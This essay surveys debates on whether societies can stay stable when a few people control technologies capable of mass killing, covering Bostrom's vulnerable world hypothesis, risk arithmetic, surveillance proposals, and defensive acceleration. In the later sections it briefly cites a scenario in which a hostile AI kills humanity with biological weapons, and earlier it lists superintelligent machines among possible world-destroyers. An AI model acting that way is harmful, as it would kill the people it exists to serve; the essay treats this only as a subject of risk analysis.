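# Stability of Societies Where a Small Elite Controls Dangerous Technology

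## What is the problem, and what are the possible answers?

Some technologies could let one person or a small group kill on a mass scale, up to the destruction of civilisation. Nuclear weapons are powerful enough, but as far as anyone knows, only states have ever had them. Engineered pathogens might one day give a laboratory team comparable power. A society with such a technology has to decide who may control it. It can restrict the technology to a few people, share it (or the means of checking it) among everyone, or try to give it up. The world takes the first approach with nuclear weapons. Whether such an arrangement can last, and on what conditions, depends on politics as much as on engineering.

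Much of the recent debate starts from "easy nukes", a thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb that uses one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and Szilard had discovered that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. Szilard could not persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the American government believed him and banned nuclear physics, dismissed physicists would try to guess the reason. Some would guess right, a few would talk, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery on their own. Once bombs started destroying cities, governments might try to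 confiscate all glass and batteries, using informants, police raids and summary execution for possession. Bostrom considers this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build another bomb.

A *dangerous technology* is one that a single person or small group could use to kill on a mass scale, or even to destroy civilisation. Its *holders* are the people or states that control it, such as the nine states that now have nuclear weapons. A *mixed society* is one in which only a few people hold the dangerous technology. If anyone could make a nuclear weapon with a battery and a window pane, no mixed society could survive for long, because anyone could become a holder.

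### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a large urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a drawn ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting longer than a decade.

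The semi-anarchic default condition has three features, all of which are present in the world today. First, states have a limited capacity for *preventive policing*, which means stopping nearly everyone from committing a given act. Every state tries to prevent murder, for example, but people still commit murders. Second, the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate where their vital security is at stake. Third, people's motives vary. Most people care a good deal about money, status or comfort, but a small share, which Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. These people would not be deterred even if they were certain to be caught.

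Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and only Type-1 is about many people having access to a devastating weapon. It covers easy nukes and any other technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation very likely. A technology that is harder to use can still qualify if it is more destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably escape destruction, but if the same team could release a pathogen that kills billions in that time, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

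In Type-2a ("safe first strike"), a few powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to use a devastating weapon, for instance because whoever strikes first escapes retaliation. In Type-2b ("worse global warming"), many people each do a little harm for ordinary reasons and the harm adds up, though none of them has anything that could kill millions. Type-0 ("surprising strangelets", after a hypothetical particle accelerator accident) is an unintended disaster from a technology that even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead with. A mixed society defends against Type-1 but not against Type-2a, since the few who still hold the dangerous technology may have quite normal reasons to use it, such as fear of each other.

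Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. In the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts the trend that makes people worry about it, that small groups are growing more destructive over time. He says he has yet to see a data series that shows this, whether for guns, germs or computer hacking. Hanson quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who wrote that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon score about the same per dollar on an index of theoretical lethality, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

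That is decent evidence about the past, but weaker evidence about inventions nobody has made yet. The physicist Michael Nielsen explains why in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). New weapons seldom turn up by chance, because people search for them, and better understanding directs the search. A few decades before Hiroshima, almost nobody suspected that two lumps of metal, each light enough to carry, could destroy a city. Nielsen gives the name "Friendly World Hypothesis" to the view that such discoveries are extremely unlikely, which is roughly the converse of Bostrom's, and he sees the two as ends of a continuum. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that a burst of rapid technological change will raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, but it also says that technology can protect. How far it protects depends on whether the technology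 is *offence-dominant*, meaning that attack is cheaper or easier than defence.

### The arithmetic of access

Suppose a society has n holders who act independently, each with the same chance p of using the technology catastrophically in a given year. Each holder has a 1 − p chance of refraining that year, so the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^n. The risk of catastrophic use is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n for the year and 1 − (1 − p)^(nt) over t years.

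If p, the yearly risk from each holder, is one in a million, a million holders create a 63 per cent risk in a single year. A hundred holders who are each a hundred times more dangerous, with p at one in ten thousand, create a risk of about 1 per cent a year, which accumulates to the same 63 per cent over a century.

When p, each holder's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, is small, the risk depends almost entirely on np, where n is the number of holders. This product is the expected number of catastrophic uses per year, and the median time until the first one is about 0.7 divided by np. The physician John Sotos derived this in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) as a model of how long technical civilisations survive. For a median of a thousand years, np has to stay below about 7 in 10,000. Sotos puts the present number of holders at roughly two, the leaders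 of the United States and Russia, so each can have a yearly chance of at most 3.5 in 10,000. To estimate how large the number might become in biotechnology, he counted almost 180,000 people who had published five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, though he acknowledges that far fewer can engineer an organism today. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the same count, assumes each person has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of creating a civilisation-ending plague, and calculates a median of 3.8 years.

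| Holders (n) | Yearly chance for each (p) | Risk in one year | Risk over a century | Median time to first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 63% | almost certain | 8 months |
| 180,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 16% | almost certain | 3.8 years |
| 2,755 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 24% | 251 years |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | 69 years |
| 2 | 3.5 in 10,000 | 0.07% | 7% | about 1,000 years |

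Real holders do not act independently, and assuming that they do can overstate or understate the risk. If all of the million holders in the earlier example would act in the same rare circumstance and never otherwise, the yearly risk drops from 63 per cent to one in a million, but they would all act at once. Contagion is a more likely form of dependence. Bostrom expects that one attack would put the idea of another in everyone's mind, and states may strike because they fear that a rival is about to. Holders can also watch and restrain each other, which the formula does not include.

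Using a single value of p for everybody is just as misleading. Suppose a plague required substantial capital as well as knowledge, and only 2,755 entities could make one. If each had a one in a million chance per year of releasing it, the median time to a release would be 251 years. If just one of them instead had a 15 per cent chance per year, as *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* assumes, the median would fall to 4.2 years. One dangerous holder can add more risk than all the others combined, so which entities a society allows to hold the technology may matter more than how many it allows.

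Admission tests, however, work only if the examiners know what to look for. Pilots, who need a licence and a medical certificate, offer a rough comparison. *No Clear Pattern*, a 2016 Flight Safety Foundation article by Linda Werfelman, reports that researchers found 13 murder-suicides by pilots over 60 years and no pattern of motives that would have helped to identify those pilots beforehand. That is a small number for aviation, but even one such act would be too many with a technology that could end civilisation.

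The value of p can also change. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group of people, and proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of it. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father, and he relies heavily on this fictional case. But if he is even partly right, harsh measures to keep n small will raise p.

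Finally, Sotos's model ends at the first use, while an earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos generalises, continues with the survivors. Cooper's model gave each of ten billion people a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half of humanity. The population took a surprisingly long 8,000 years on average to fall below 4,000, probably because each disaster also killed potential attackers.

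### How a mixed society can fail

*Stability* is an arrangement's capacity to last without catastrophic use, spread of the technology beyond its holders, revolt or coup. Catastrophic use need not be malicious. Sotos includes stupidity, ineptitude and unsafe design among the causes, along with hatred and lust for power. The technology can spread through theft, careless talk or independent rediscovery, and sometimes people reveal a secret on principle. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb over the government's legal objections. The article's author, Howard Morland, thought that secrecy itself helped to sustain the nuclear establishment.

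In a revolt, people without the technology try to overthrow those who have it. Holders may try to prevent this by promising good treatment, but they face a *commitment problem*, because a promise is hard to believe when the promiser will later have the power and a reason to break it. In a coup, some of the holders or their guards seize control from the others. Rulers who depend on armed men face the *guardianship dilemma*, because forces strong enough to protect a ruler are also strong enough to overthrow one. Bostrom notes that during the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters at one point had all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. One failure can also lead to another, since holders who fear a revolt may use the technology to stop it, and a coup may leave weapons unguarded.

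A society can avoid all of this and still be a terrible place to live. A tyranny may be stable because its rulers are ruthless and well informed. Bostrom warns that better means of social control could help despots protect themselves from rebellion. He adds that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, the regime might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. *Lock-in* is the usual term for a condition in which nobody can any longer change the rulers or institutions from within.

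### The hierarchical and the egalitarian answer

The *hierarchical answer* is that safety requires leaving the technology with a few people and policing everyone else. In the formula, this keeps n small and tries to lower p by choosing the holders carefully. Its supporters disagree about who the few should be and how closely to watch the rest, up to the near-universal surveillance that Bostrom describes. The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* presents a monopoly as the only reasonable option, with the American and Chinese governments as the likely monopolists and advanced AI as the technology. A commenter under another post, *Consequences of increased ability to kill*, sketches a class system in which people who want advanced technology must undergo regular brain scans, and compulsory changes to their minds if they appear to be a threat. A lower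 class in this system avoids the scans but may use only preindustrial tools.

The *egalitarian answer* is that safety requires equal standing, which can mean that everyone has the technology, everyone has defences against it, everyone shares in overseeing those who operate it, or nobody has it. Abolition sets n to zero, defences reduce the damage from each use, and common oversight accepts a few holders but makes them answer to everyone else. Universal possession makes n enormous, so it has to bring p down almost to zero. *Consequences of increased ability to kill* leans towards universal possession. It suggests studying societies in which anyone can kill anyone at any time, to learn which norms let people live together, and proposes a rule against being the first to use force. A reply to the post on concentrated power reaches an egalitarian view from a worry about domination. It argues that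 the masses gained political power when a peasant could learn to shoot a knight, and that they will keep it only as long as they can still do the powerful some harm.

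## Why would anyone leave dangerous technology to a few?

The case for the hierarchical answer begins with people who would kill on a mass scale if they could. Its supporters word it differently, but the reasoning usually runs like this:

1. As technology advances, mass killing becomes cheaper and easier, until a small group or a single person can do it.
2. In a large population, some people would do it.
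3. The threat of punishment does not deter them.
4. Defences cannot reliably stop their attacks or limit the damage.
5. Safety therefore requires keeping the technology out of their hands, or stopping them before they use it.
6. Nobody can reliably pick these people out beforehand, so the restrictions have to cover everyone except a few holders.

### How Bostrom arrives at surveillance

Bostrom reaches this conclusion by elimination. He considers four ways to protect a civilisation from a technology that would otherwise destroy it: restricting invention, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more effectively, and governing the world as a whole.

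He thinks halting all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe if it succeeded, because humanity would stagnate for good. He finds it more sensible to give up particular lines of research, such as laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that could make bomb material easier to produce. He would also speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, but if attack keeps its advantage over defense in the long run, this would only delay the danger.

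Changing people's motives would achieve surprisingly little. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people who would use such weapons to devastate civilisation, might cut the risk from easily available weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be, he assumes it could let an average person kill anywhere from a million people to everyone, with each factor of ten roughly equally likely. That range covers almost four factors of ten, and halving the number of attackers offsets only 0.3 of one, so it would prevent devastation in about 8 per cent of cases. In the others, either there were too few attackers to devastate civilisation anyway, or half as many would still be enough. Screening people is more useful while a technology is new and requires a specialised laboratory, since there are fewer people to check.

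Secrecy and controls on materials can fail, as they do in the easy-nukes story, and threats of punishment do not deter the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide. The remaining option is preventive policing more extensive than any in history.

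He illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they come in and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide identities until an investigation needs them. Software and human supervisors watch the officers.

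Bostrom calculates that the world could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of its economic output if the system cost $140 per person per year. That would be about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. He thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many crimes. But he assumes prices could fall to $140 rather than deriving the figure from a budget. The figure also doesn't measure how well the system would work. If it produced one false alarm per person per year, the monitoring stations would have to handle about 22 million alarms a day.

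Policing within countries is not enough if one country opts out. A pathogen that could kill billions is just as dangerous when it comes from a state that values privacy, so Bostrom considers it unacceptable for even one state to refuse the necessary controls. States may also be tempted to use the technology themselves. An effective global authority could forbid this. It could order all nuclear weapons dismantled and send inspectors, or it could keep an arsenal in case somebody tried to rebuild one. If it kept the arsenal, the world would be a mixed society with the authority as the only holder. For this argument, the authority could be a single superpower instead of a world parliament, provided it was dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency.

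Bostrom also doubts that governments can safely wait until the danger is obvious. A surveillance system takes years to build, but within a week of a laboratory publishing a result, a blogger might explain how to turn it into a weapon. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, though he admits this would be "turnkey totalitarianism". To make abuse harder, he suggests designing the system so that several independent parties must give permission before anyone can use it.

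He concedes other dangers. An intolerant majority could use surveillance to impose its views on every part of life, and people who believe everything they say is recorded may become timid and conventional. A world authority would be remote from the people it governed, and might act slowly or gradually stop serving their interests. More capable states might even make war worse, because the bloodiest wars so far depended on governments that could tax, conscript and spread propaganda effectively.

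For these reasons he calls his conclusion *pro tanto*. It supports surveillance and global governance in proportion to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but it does not settle whether they would be desirable overall. Readers often miss this qualification, perhaps because the freedom tags are more memorable. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks on staff in some laboratories. A few closely monitored companies could also sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that not just anyone could buy a synthesis machine.

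### A libertarian's dilemma

Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, reluctantly comes to a similar conclusion in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020). He presents the argument as an important objection to libertarianism that he finds hard to answer. The title is deliberately provocative, as he uses "tyranny" to mean a very intrusive state and sees no case for concentration camps or a ban on criticising the government.

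Huemer begins by estimating that if humanity survived for another million years at its present size, with lives of 80 years, there would be about 100 trillion future people. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century would then mean an expected loss of 100 million lives. He admits that the inputs are guesses, and the result also depends on counting people who do not yet exist. The rest of his argument does not need this calculation, because the death of everyone now alive would be bad enough.

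Huemer says that technologies tend to produce larger effects for less money, time and skill, and to be "pervertable", meaning that people can turn them to harmful ends. A cheap device for modifying organisms could create a cute, long-lived kitten, or a virus that spreads like Covid-19 and is as deadly as AIDS. If these trends continue for long enough, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily. People are so diverse that at least one in eight billion would want to, and Huemer predicts that humanity would be gone the next day.

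He considers three responses and leaves a fourth blank for his readers to fill in:

| Option | What Huemer finds wanting |
|---|---|
| Control only the most dangerous technologies | This has worked while there were few of them, but there will be more, and nobody can foresee every way to misuse a new one |
| Build defences | The same problem of foresight applies, and destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them |
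| Monitor everyone at all times, government officials above all | It might work, but it means the end of privacy, and until now freer societies have been better off in almost every way |
| "A better alternative" | He asks readers to supply one |

He supports his claim that defence loses to offence with a Cold War story. When the Soviet Union was considering a missile defence system, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviets that the United States would respond by building more missiles. A missile cost less than the means to shoot one down, and the Soviets gave up the idea. The missile is a good example of an offence-dominant weapon, but it cannot show that every future weapon will be like it. If defence were cheap against the technologies that matter most, the case for monitoring everyone would be much weaker.

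Readers proposed other solutions. One hoped that genetic engineering could produce people who would never want to destroy humanity, and another thought upbringing might. Huemer replied that evolution shaped us to survive and culture teaches us not to murder, yet suicides and murders still happen. They are rare, but not rare enough if eight billion people can each kill everybody. He told a reader who expected humanity to spread to other planets that we seem much closer to being able to wipe out a planet than to settling a new one.

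The most difficult comment for Huemer was that the state has historically been a small group's best tool for destroying whole peoples. He agreed, but said that this did not help with dangerous individuals and that we need a solution to all the risks. He had presented monitoring as a solution to one of them.

### Who would press the button?

Both versions assume that some people would use a technology capable of destroying civilisation. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, tests this by asking who would press a doomsday button if every person on Earth had one. Anyone who deliberately caused human extinction would have to be willing to die and want everyone else dead. That excludes many of the people usually considered dangerous. North Korea's leaders want to stay in power, al-Qaeda wants to change the world, and suicide bombers generally die for a group that they hope will live on.

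*Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) lists among those who remain apocalyptic believers who think the world has to be destroyed to be saved, and radical environmentalists who would sacrifice humanity for the biosphere. It also includes some negative utilitarians, who hold that morality is about minimising suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this view seems to recommend painlessly ending the human race, since nobody would be left to suffer. Torres also lists superintelligent machines, and people with private grudges, who may be the largest group.

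The evidence about grudges comes from individual cases. Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999. Their propane bombs, which failed to explode, could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria. Torres thinks it plausible that they would have pressed a doomsday button. In 2004 Marvin Heemeyer, a welder who had quarrelled with his town over zoning, armoured a bulldozer and spent two hours demolishing buildings before he shot himself. Torres asks what such a man would do if he resented civilisation as a whole. But nobody else died in Heemeyer's attack, and some residents believed he had tried to avoid hurting anyone, so it is weak evidence that someone like him would want to end the world.

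Groups provide only slightly better evidence. Bostrom points out that al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. But in later interviews, Aum members said they had hoped to survive an apocalypse and rebuild the world, which is different from wanting to end humanity. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) looked for groups with both the motive and the means to cause human extinction and found none. The groups usually lacked the means, but Kallenborn and Ackerman think that one with both could emerge.

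The argument for leaving dangerous technology to a few does not depend on anyone wanting human extinction. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes four goals people might have: to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, start an apocalyptic war, or cause extinction. Someone with any of these goals might use a dangerous technology, and would not have to be suicidal to pursue the first three.

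There is therefore good evidence that some people would commit mass murder on a far larger scale if they could, but hardly any evidence of how many would. Bostrom's figure of one in a million is a guess. If everyone had the technology, the exact figure would matter little, because even one person in a hundred million would mean 80 potential attackers. If only a few thousand specialists could use it, there might be no attackers among them or several, and the case for drastic restrictions would be much harder to judge.

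### Is the remedy worse than the danger?

If Robin Hanson is right to doubt that small groups are becoming deadlier, the argument is undermined at its first step. His post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly's 2012 claim that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Even if Kelly is right, his claim leaves out small groups. The nineteen hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people with aircraft that other people had designed, built and paid for. One of Hanson's readers similarly pointed out that thieves do not pay the high cost of nuclear weapons.

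Hanson also worries about the remedy. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he thinks the same may happen when policy starts from very unlikely disasters. A scenario in which a lone attacker kills billions supports more government, one in which a world government becomes a permanent tyranny supports less, and the two are hard to weigh. He also thinks that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites the policy response to fears about nanotechnology. Bostrom says little about the drawbacks of stronger government because they are well known. Hanson replies that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits should look for unfamiliar drawbacks too. Bostrom could accept nearly all of this, since he claims only to have found one consideration, not to have weighed them all. Hanson's objections are a more serious problem for anyone who treats the panopticon as a plan.

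Another critic argues that a world government with such powers would be a mistake even if preventing catastrophe were all that mattered, because it would raise the total risk. To prevent disasters indefinitely, it would have to stay in power, which would give it a motive to crush dissent. Many of the deadliest events in history were massacres and famines that states inflicted on their own populations. The government would also have a motive to suppress any invention that might strengthen its opponents, while developing the most dangerous weapons for itself. It might also fail to solve problems that it had the power to solve. Most governments could abolish wasteful farm subsidies, but they keep them because a small and well-organised group benefits. Limits on research could also block the vaccines and other protective inventions that would make surveillance unnecessary.

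Defenders of Bostrom can answer parts of this. If vaccines or masks were enough to prevent devastation, the technology would not count as a black ball. An attacker also needs to release a virus only once, whereas a vaccine has to reach almost everybody in time. And strong controls might be necessary only during an unusually dangerous period. The critic replies that this last point assumes a reliable way to take the powers back afterwards, and nobody in the debate has described one. A government's own capacity for mass killing therefore belongs in the calculation from the start, though this doesn't prove that total risk would rise, which would require an estimate of both dangers.

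In *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2018), the law professor Craig Lerner argues against global government as a remedy for existential threats, first by questioning whether it is feasible. Countries that expect to gain from artificial intelligence or nanotechnology will not want to give up control of them, and small teams can do some of the research cheaply and out of sight. But the ability of small teams to work unnoticed is also a reason to watch them more closely. Lerner acknowledges that inspectors could not enforce the rules without investigative powers, which would create problems of their own.

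Lerner also fears groupthink. A single institution tends to settle on one view of the future, and experts are often wrong. In the mid-1980s, very few people expected the Soviet Union to disappear within years. Separate teams may also be better at finding solutions. Lerner calculates that if ten teams work independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

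The same formula also explains why wide access is so dangerous. More independent attempts improve the odds of finding a vaccine, where one success is enough, but they also raise the odds of a disaster that takes only one failure. Suppose that 190 states are each responsible for containing a deadly pathogen, and each has a 99 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that they all succeed is 0.99^190, or about 15 per cent. Lerner's arithmetic supports having many countries research defences, but not relying on them all to contain weapons.

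Lerner's best argument is about accountability. Voters can punish a national government that fails them, but it is unclear whom a global authority would answer to, and Lerner thinks that leaders who believe they are saving humanity may trample on anyone who disagrees. He therefore counts a global sovereign with modern technology among the possible catastrophic risks. His model of accountable government is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, which is an awkward choice because the project created one of the dangers that global government was meant to control. He objects to a single world authority, not to concentration as such, since most people would still lack the technology if national governments kept it.

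### If attack is cheaper than defence, is concentration acceptable?

The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that a monopoly would probably be tolerable as well as necessary. Most of its reasoning applies to any offence-dominant technology, not only weapons developed with AI. Mutual deterrence becomes less reliable as the number of armed parties grows. Defence gets ever more expensive, because defenders have to cover every weakness while an attacker can concentrate on one, for example by releasing two pandemics at once. A central authority would therefore have to get the technology first and keep others from getting it. It could still let ordinary people use versions with the dangerous capabilities removed, such as a medical research system that refuses to design pathogens.

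The post is fairly optimistic about how the holders would treat everyone else. If advanced technology made society extremely rich, a good life for the whole population would cost the holders only a tiny share of their wealth, so a little altruism among a few of them would be enough to provide it. Less generous holders could not simply push the altruists aside, because the altruists would have the same weapons and could threaten to retaliate. The post compares the altruists to North Korea, whose nuclear weapons stop the far stronger United States from imposing its will.

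The commenter who credits firearms with giving the masses political power came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The commenter argues that people also have an urge to dominate others, often stronger than the urge to help them, and that a population with no means of resistance would depend on which urge prevailed. The commenter cites North Korea as an example, because its weapons protect the regime while its citizens have no way to threaten their rulers. The commenter wants cheap offence-dominant weapons to be widely available and expects them to let small groups harm a powerful state without defeating it. That would be a useful check if the damage stayed limited, but not if the weapon were a pathogen that could kill billions.

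Each side has found a real weakness in the other's position. The commenter has no answer for someone who wants to use the weapon, not just threaten with it. The post's argument depends on at least one holder being kind and on the kind holders keeping their weapons.

The whole case for restriction has the same gap, since all of its premises are about the people it would exclude. If they are true, a society has a strong reason to limit access to technologies that are cheap, devastating and hard to defend against. But they do not show that the people who keep access will be careful. Torres illustrates how much that matters by supposing that 500 people in a world of ten billion each have a doomsday button, and that each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance of destruction within ten years is then over 99 per cent, even though none of the 500 is malicious.

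The premises also don't show that the holders will be well-meaning or subject to any control. Huemer observes that the American president has about 4,000 nuclear weapons and the legal authority to launch a first strike at any time and for any reason. The researcher Luke Kemp argues that powerful institutions already create most of the danger, and Torres now wants to combine Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom" with the study of lone attackers. A society that accepts the argument for limiting access still has to find holders it can trust and a way to keep the arrangement going after they are gone.

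## What would it mean to rely on everyone instead?

Egalitarians want to avoid having to find people who can be trusted with dangerous technology. Their answer has four versions: everyone has the weapon, everyone has the defences, everyone has the power to watch others, or nobody has the weapon. Each needs a separate test because an argument for one is often a poor argument for another. A world in which everyone owns a deadly pathogen has little in common with one in which everyone owns an air filter. All four versions have to cope with the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

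### Everyone has the weapon

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes claims that people are roughly equal in the power to kill. The weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others who feel threatened. Hobbes thinks this equality leads to conflict, because people with similar abilities have similar hopes, so they want the same things and become enemies. Each has reason to fear the others, and the most reasonable way to deal with that fear is to attack first. He concludes that people can escape only through hierarchy, by submitting to a ruler strong enough to frighten them all.

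Someone who favours universal possession can reply that fear also restrains people. Some anthropologists think weapons kept hunter-gatherer bands equal, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected a gradual spread of nuclear weapons to make states more cautious. Deterrence works on a calculating attacker when q × C is greater than B, where B is what he hopes to gain, C is what he would lose if the victim retaliated, and q is the chance of retaliation. A state that launches a missile is easy to locate and has a great deal to lose, so both q and C are high.

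If the attacker is anonymous, q is almost zero. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, points out in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that someone can release an artificial plague, unlike a nuclear weapon, without anyone being able to tell who made it. For an attacker who wants to die, C is close to zero, and arming more people does not raise it. Retaliation may also be useless or harmful, because nobody can answer a plague with another plague and hit only the culprit.

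If everyone had access to the technology, deterrence would have to work almost perfectly. For civilisation to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, each of the eight billion holders could have at most a one-in-11-trillion chance of using it catastrophically in any year. One person with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance would exceed the limit for everyone combined, and by Bostrom's guess the residual has over 8,000 members.

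Universal possession might not last either. Buterin argues in *d/acc* (2025) that where attack is easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody posing as a protector and taking power permanently. Such a protector would be much like Hobbes's sovereign.

### Everyone has the defences

Buterin's alternative is "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. It means speeding up technologies that protect people, and preferring those that work without a powerful central authority. He thinks free government does best where defence is easy. Mountains make invasion difficult in Switzerland, which leaves much of its power to its cantons, and they also protected the stateless peoples of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia. The open Eurasian steppe had no such barriers, and its societies were not free. These examples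 are suggestive, but Afghanistan is also mountainous and has seldom had a liberal government.

He describes defences of four kinds:

- **Physical:** local supplies of food and power, and communications that survive a war. Buterin expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains, not from the blast and initial radiation.
- **Biological:** air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, tests of wastewater for new diseases, and vaccines that ordinary medical facilities can make.
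- **Cyber:** secure chips in phones, and software that isolates programs from one another.
- **Information:** tools such as Community Notes, which attaches corrections to social media posts when users from across the political spectrum approve of them.

Defences have a great advantage against the apocalyptic residual because they work whatever the attacker's motive. An air filter works without anyone having to identify, understand or deter him. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin answers a scenario in which a hostile AI kills humanity with biological weapons, and estimates how far such measures could slow an airborne disease. Better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant tests that let infected people know to stay at home by a factor of 3, and a stimulated immune system by 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18 (he gives a range of 10 to 20), which he says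 would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

That is only true near the top of his range. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others, and an outbreak dies out when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Dividing by 18 gives between 0.7 and 1, but dividing by 10 gives between 1.2 and 1.8, so the disease would still spread. An attacker could also try to design something more contagious than measles. Still, the estimate shows that several imperfect defences can be effective together.

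Vaccines are less promising against a determined attacker. Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* argues that nobody understands the human body well enough, or can alter it enough, to turn it into a fortress. It quotes the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expects vaccines to fail reliably against an adversary who can generate a thousand new variants that evade immunity. This is a serious objection to relying on medicine, but a much weaker one to relying on filters and lamps, which do not depend on recognising a particular virus. The essay also recommends filters and lamps, along with efforts to stop anyone making such weapons.

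Software is easier to defend because programmers can rewrite it. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* reports that Buterin thinks AI can now help prove mathematically that even a very complicated program is secure. He adds that the definition of "secure" may be more than a thousand lines long and still leave out something important.

Even where defence could win, somebody has to build it in time. Nielsen notes that safety is largely a public good, which markets undersupply because people benefit from it without paying, and that neither Buterin nor Bostrom has solved this problem. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), observes that not even Covid-19 led to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp doubt that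 anyone can predict decades in advance which future technologies will be dangerous. Buterin accepts that the categories are blurred, but filters and lamps are fairly easy to classify.

Buterin would rather protect everyone from attackers ("armor the sheep") than hunt the attackers down. Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario Buterin was answering, agrees that defence is better when it is available, but says societies deal with murder by hunting murderers because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible. Buterin concedes that defence does not work in every field. He also sets three conditions for it to succeed against a powerful enemy, all of which a would-be world ruler would presumably try to undermine. Local authorities have to run the defences independently, the enemy must not be able to disable them all at once by hacking, and people have to want protection.

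Spreading defences makes catastrophe less likely, but it doesn't necessarily make power more equal, because rulers can use defences too. A government whose members are safe from every weapon has less reason to fear the people it mistreats.

### Everyone can watch everyone

The physicist and novelist David Brin would give everyone the power to watch. His book *The Transparent Society*, as P2P Foundation's *Transparent Society* summarises it, calls for "reciprocal transparency", in which the public should be able to watch police stations if police cameras watch the public. Brin expects surveillance to spread regardless of the law. He thinks privacy rules would then stop ordinary people from watching, while governments, the rich and criminals continued to do so in secret.

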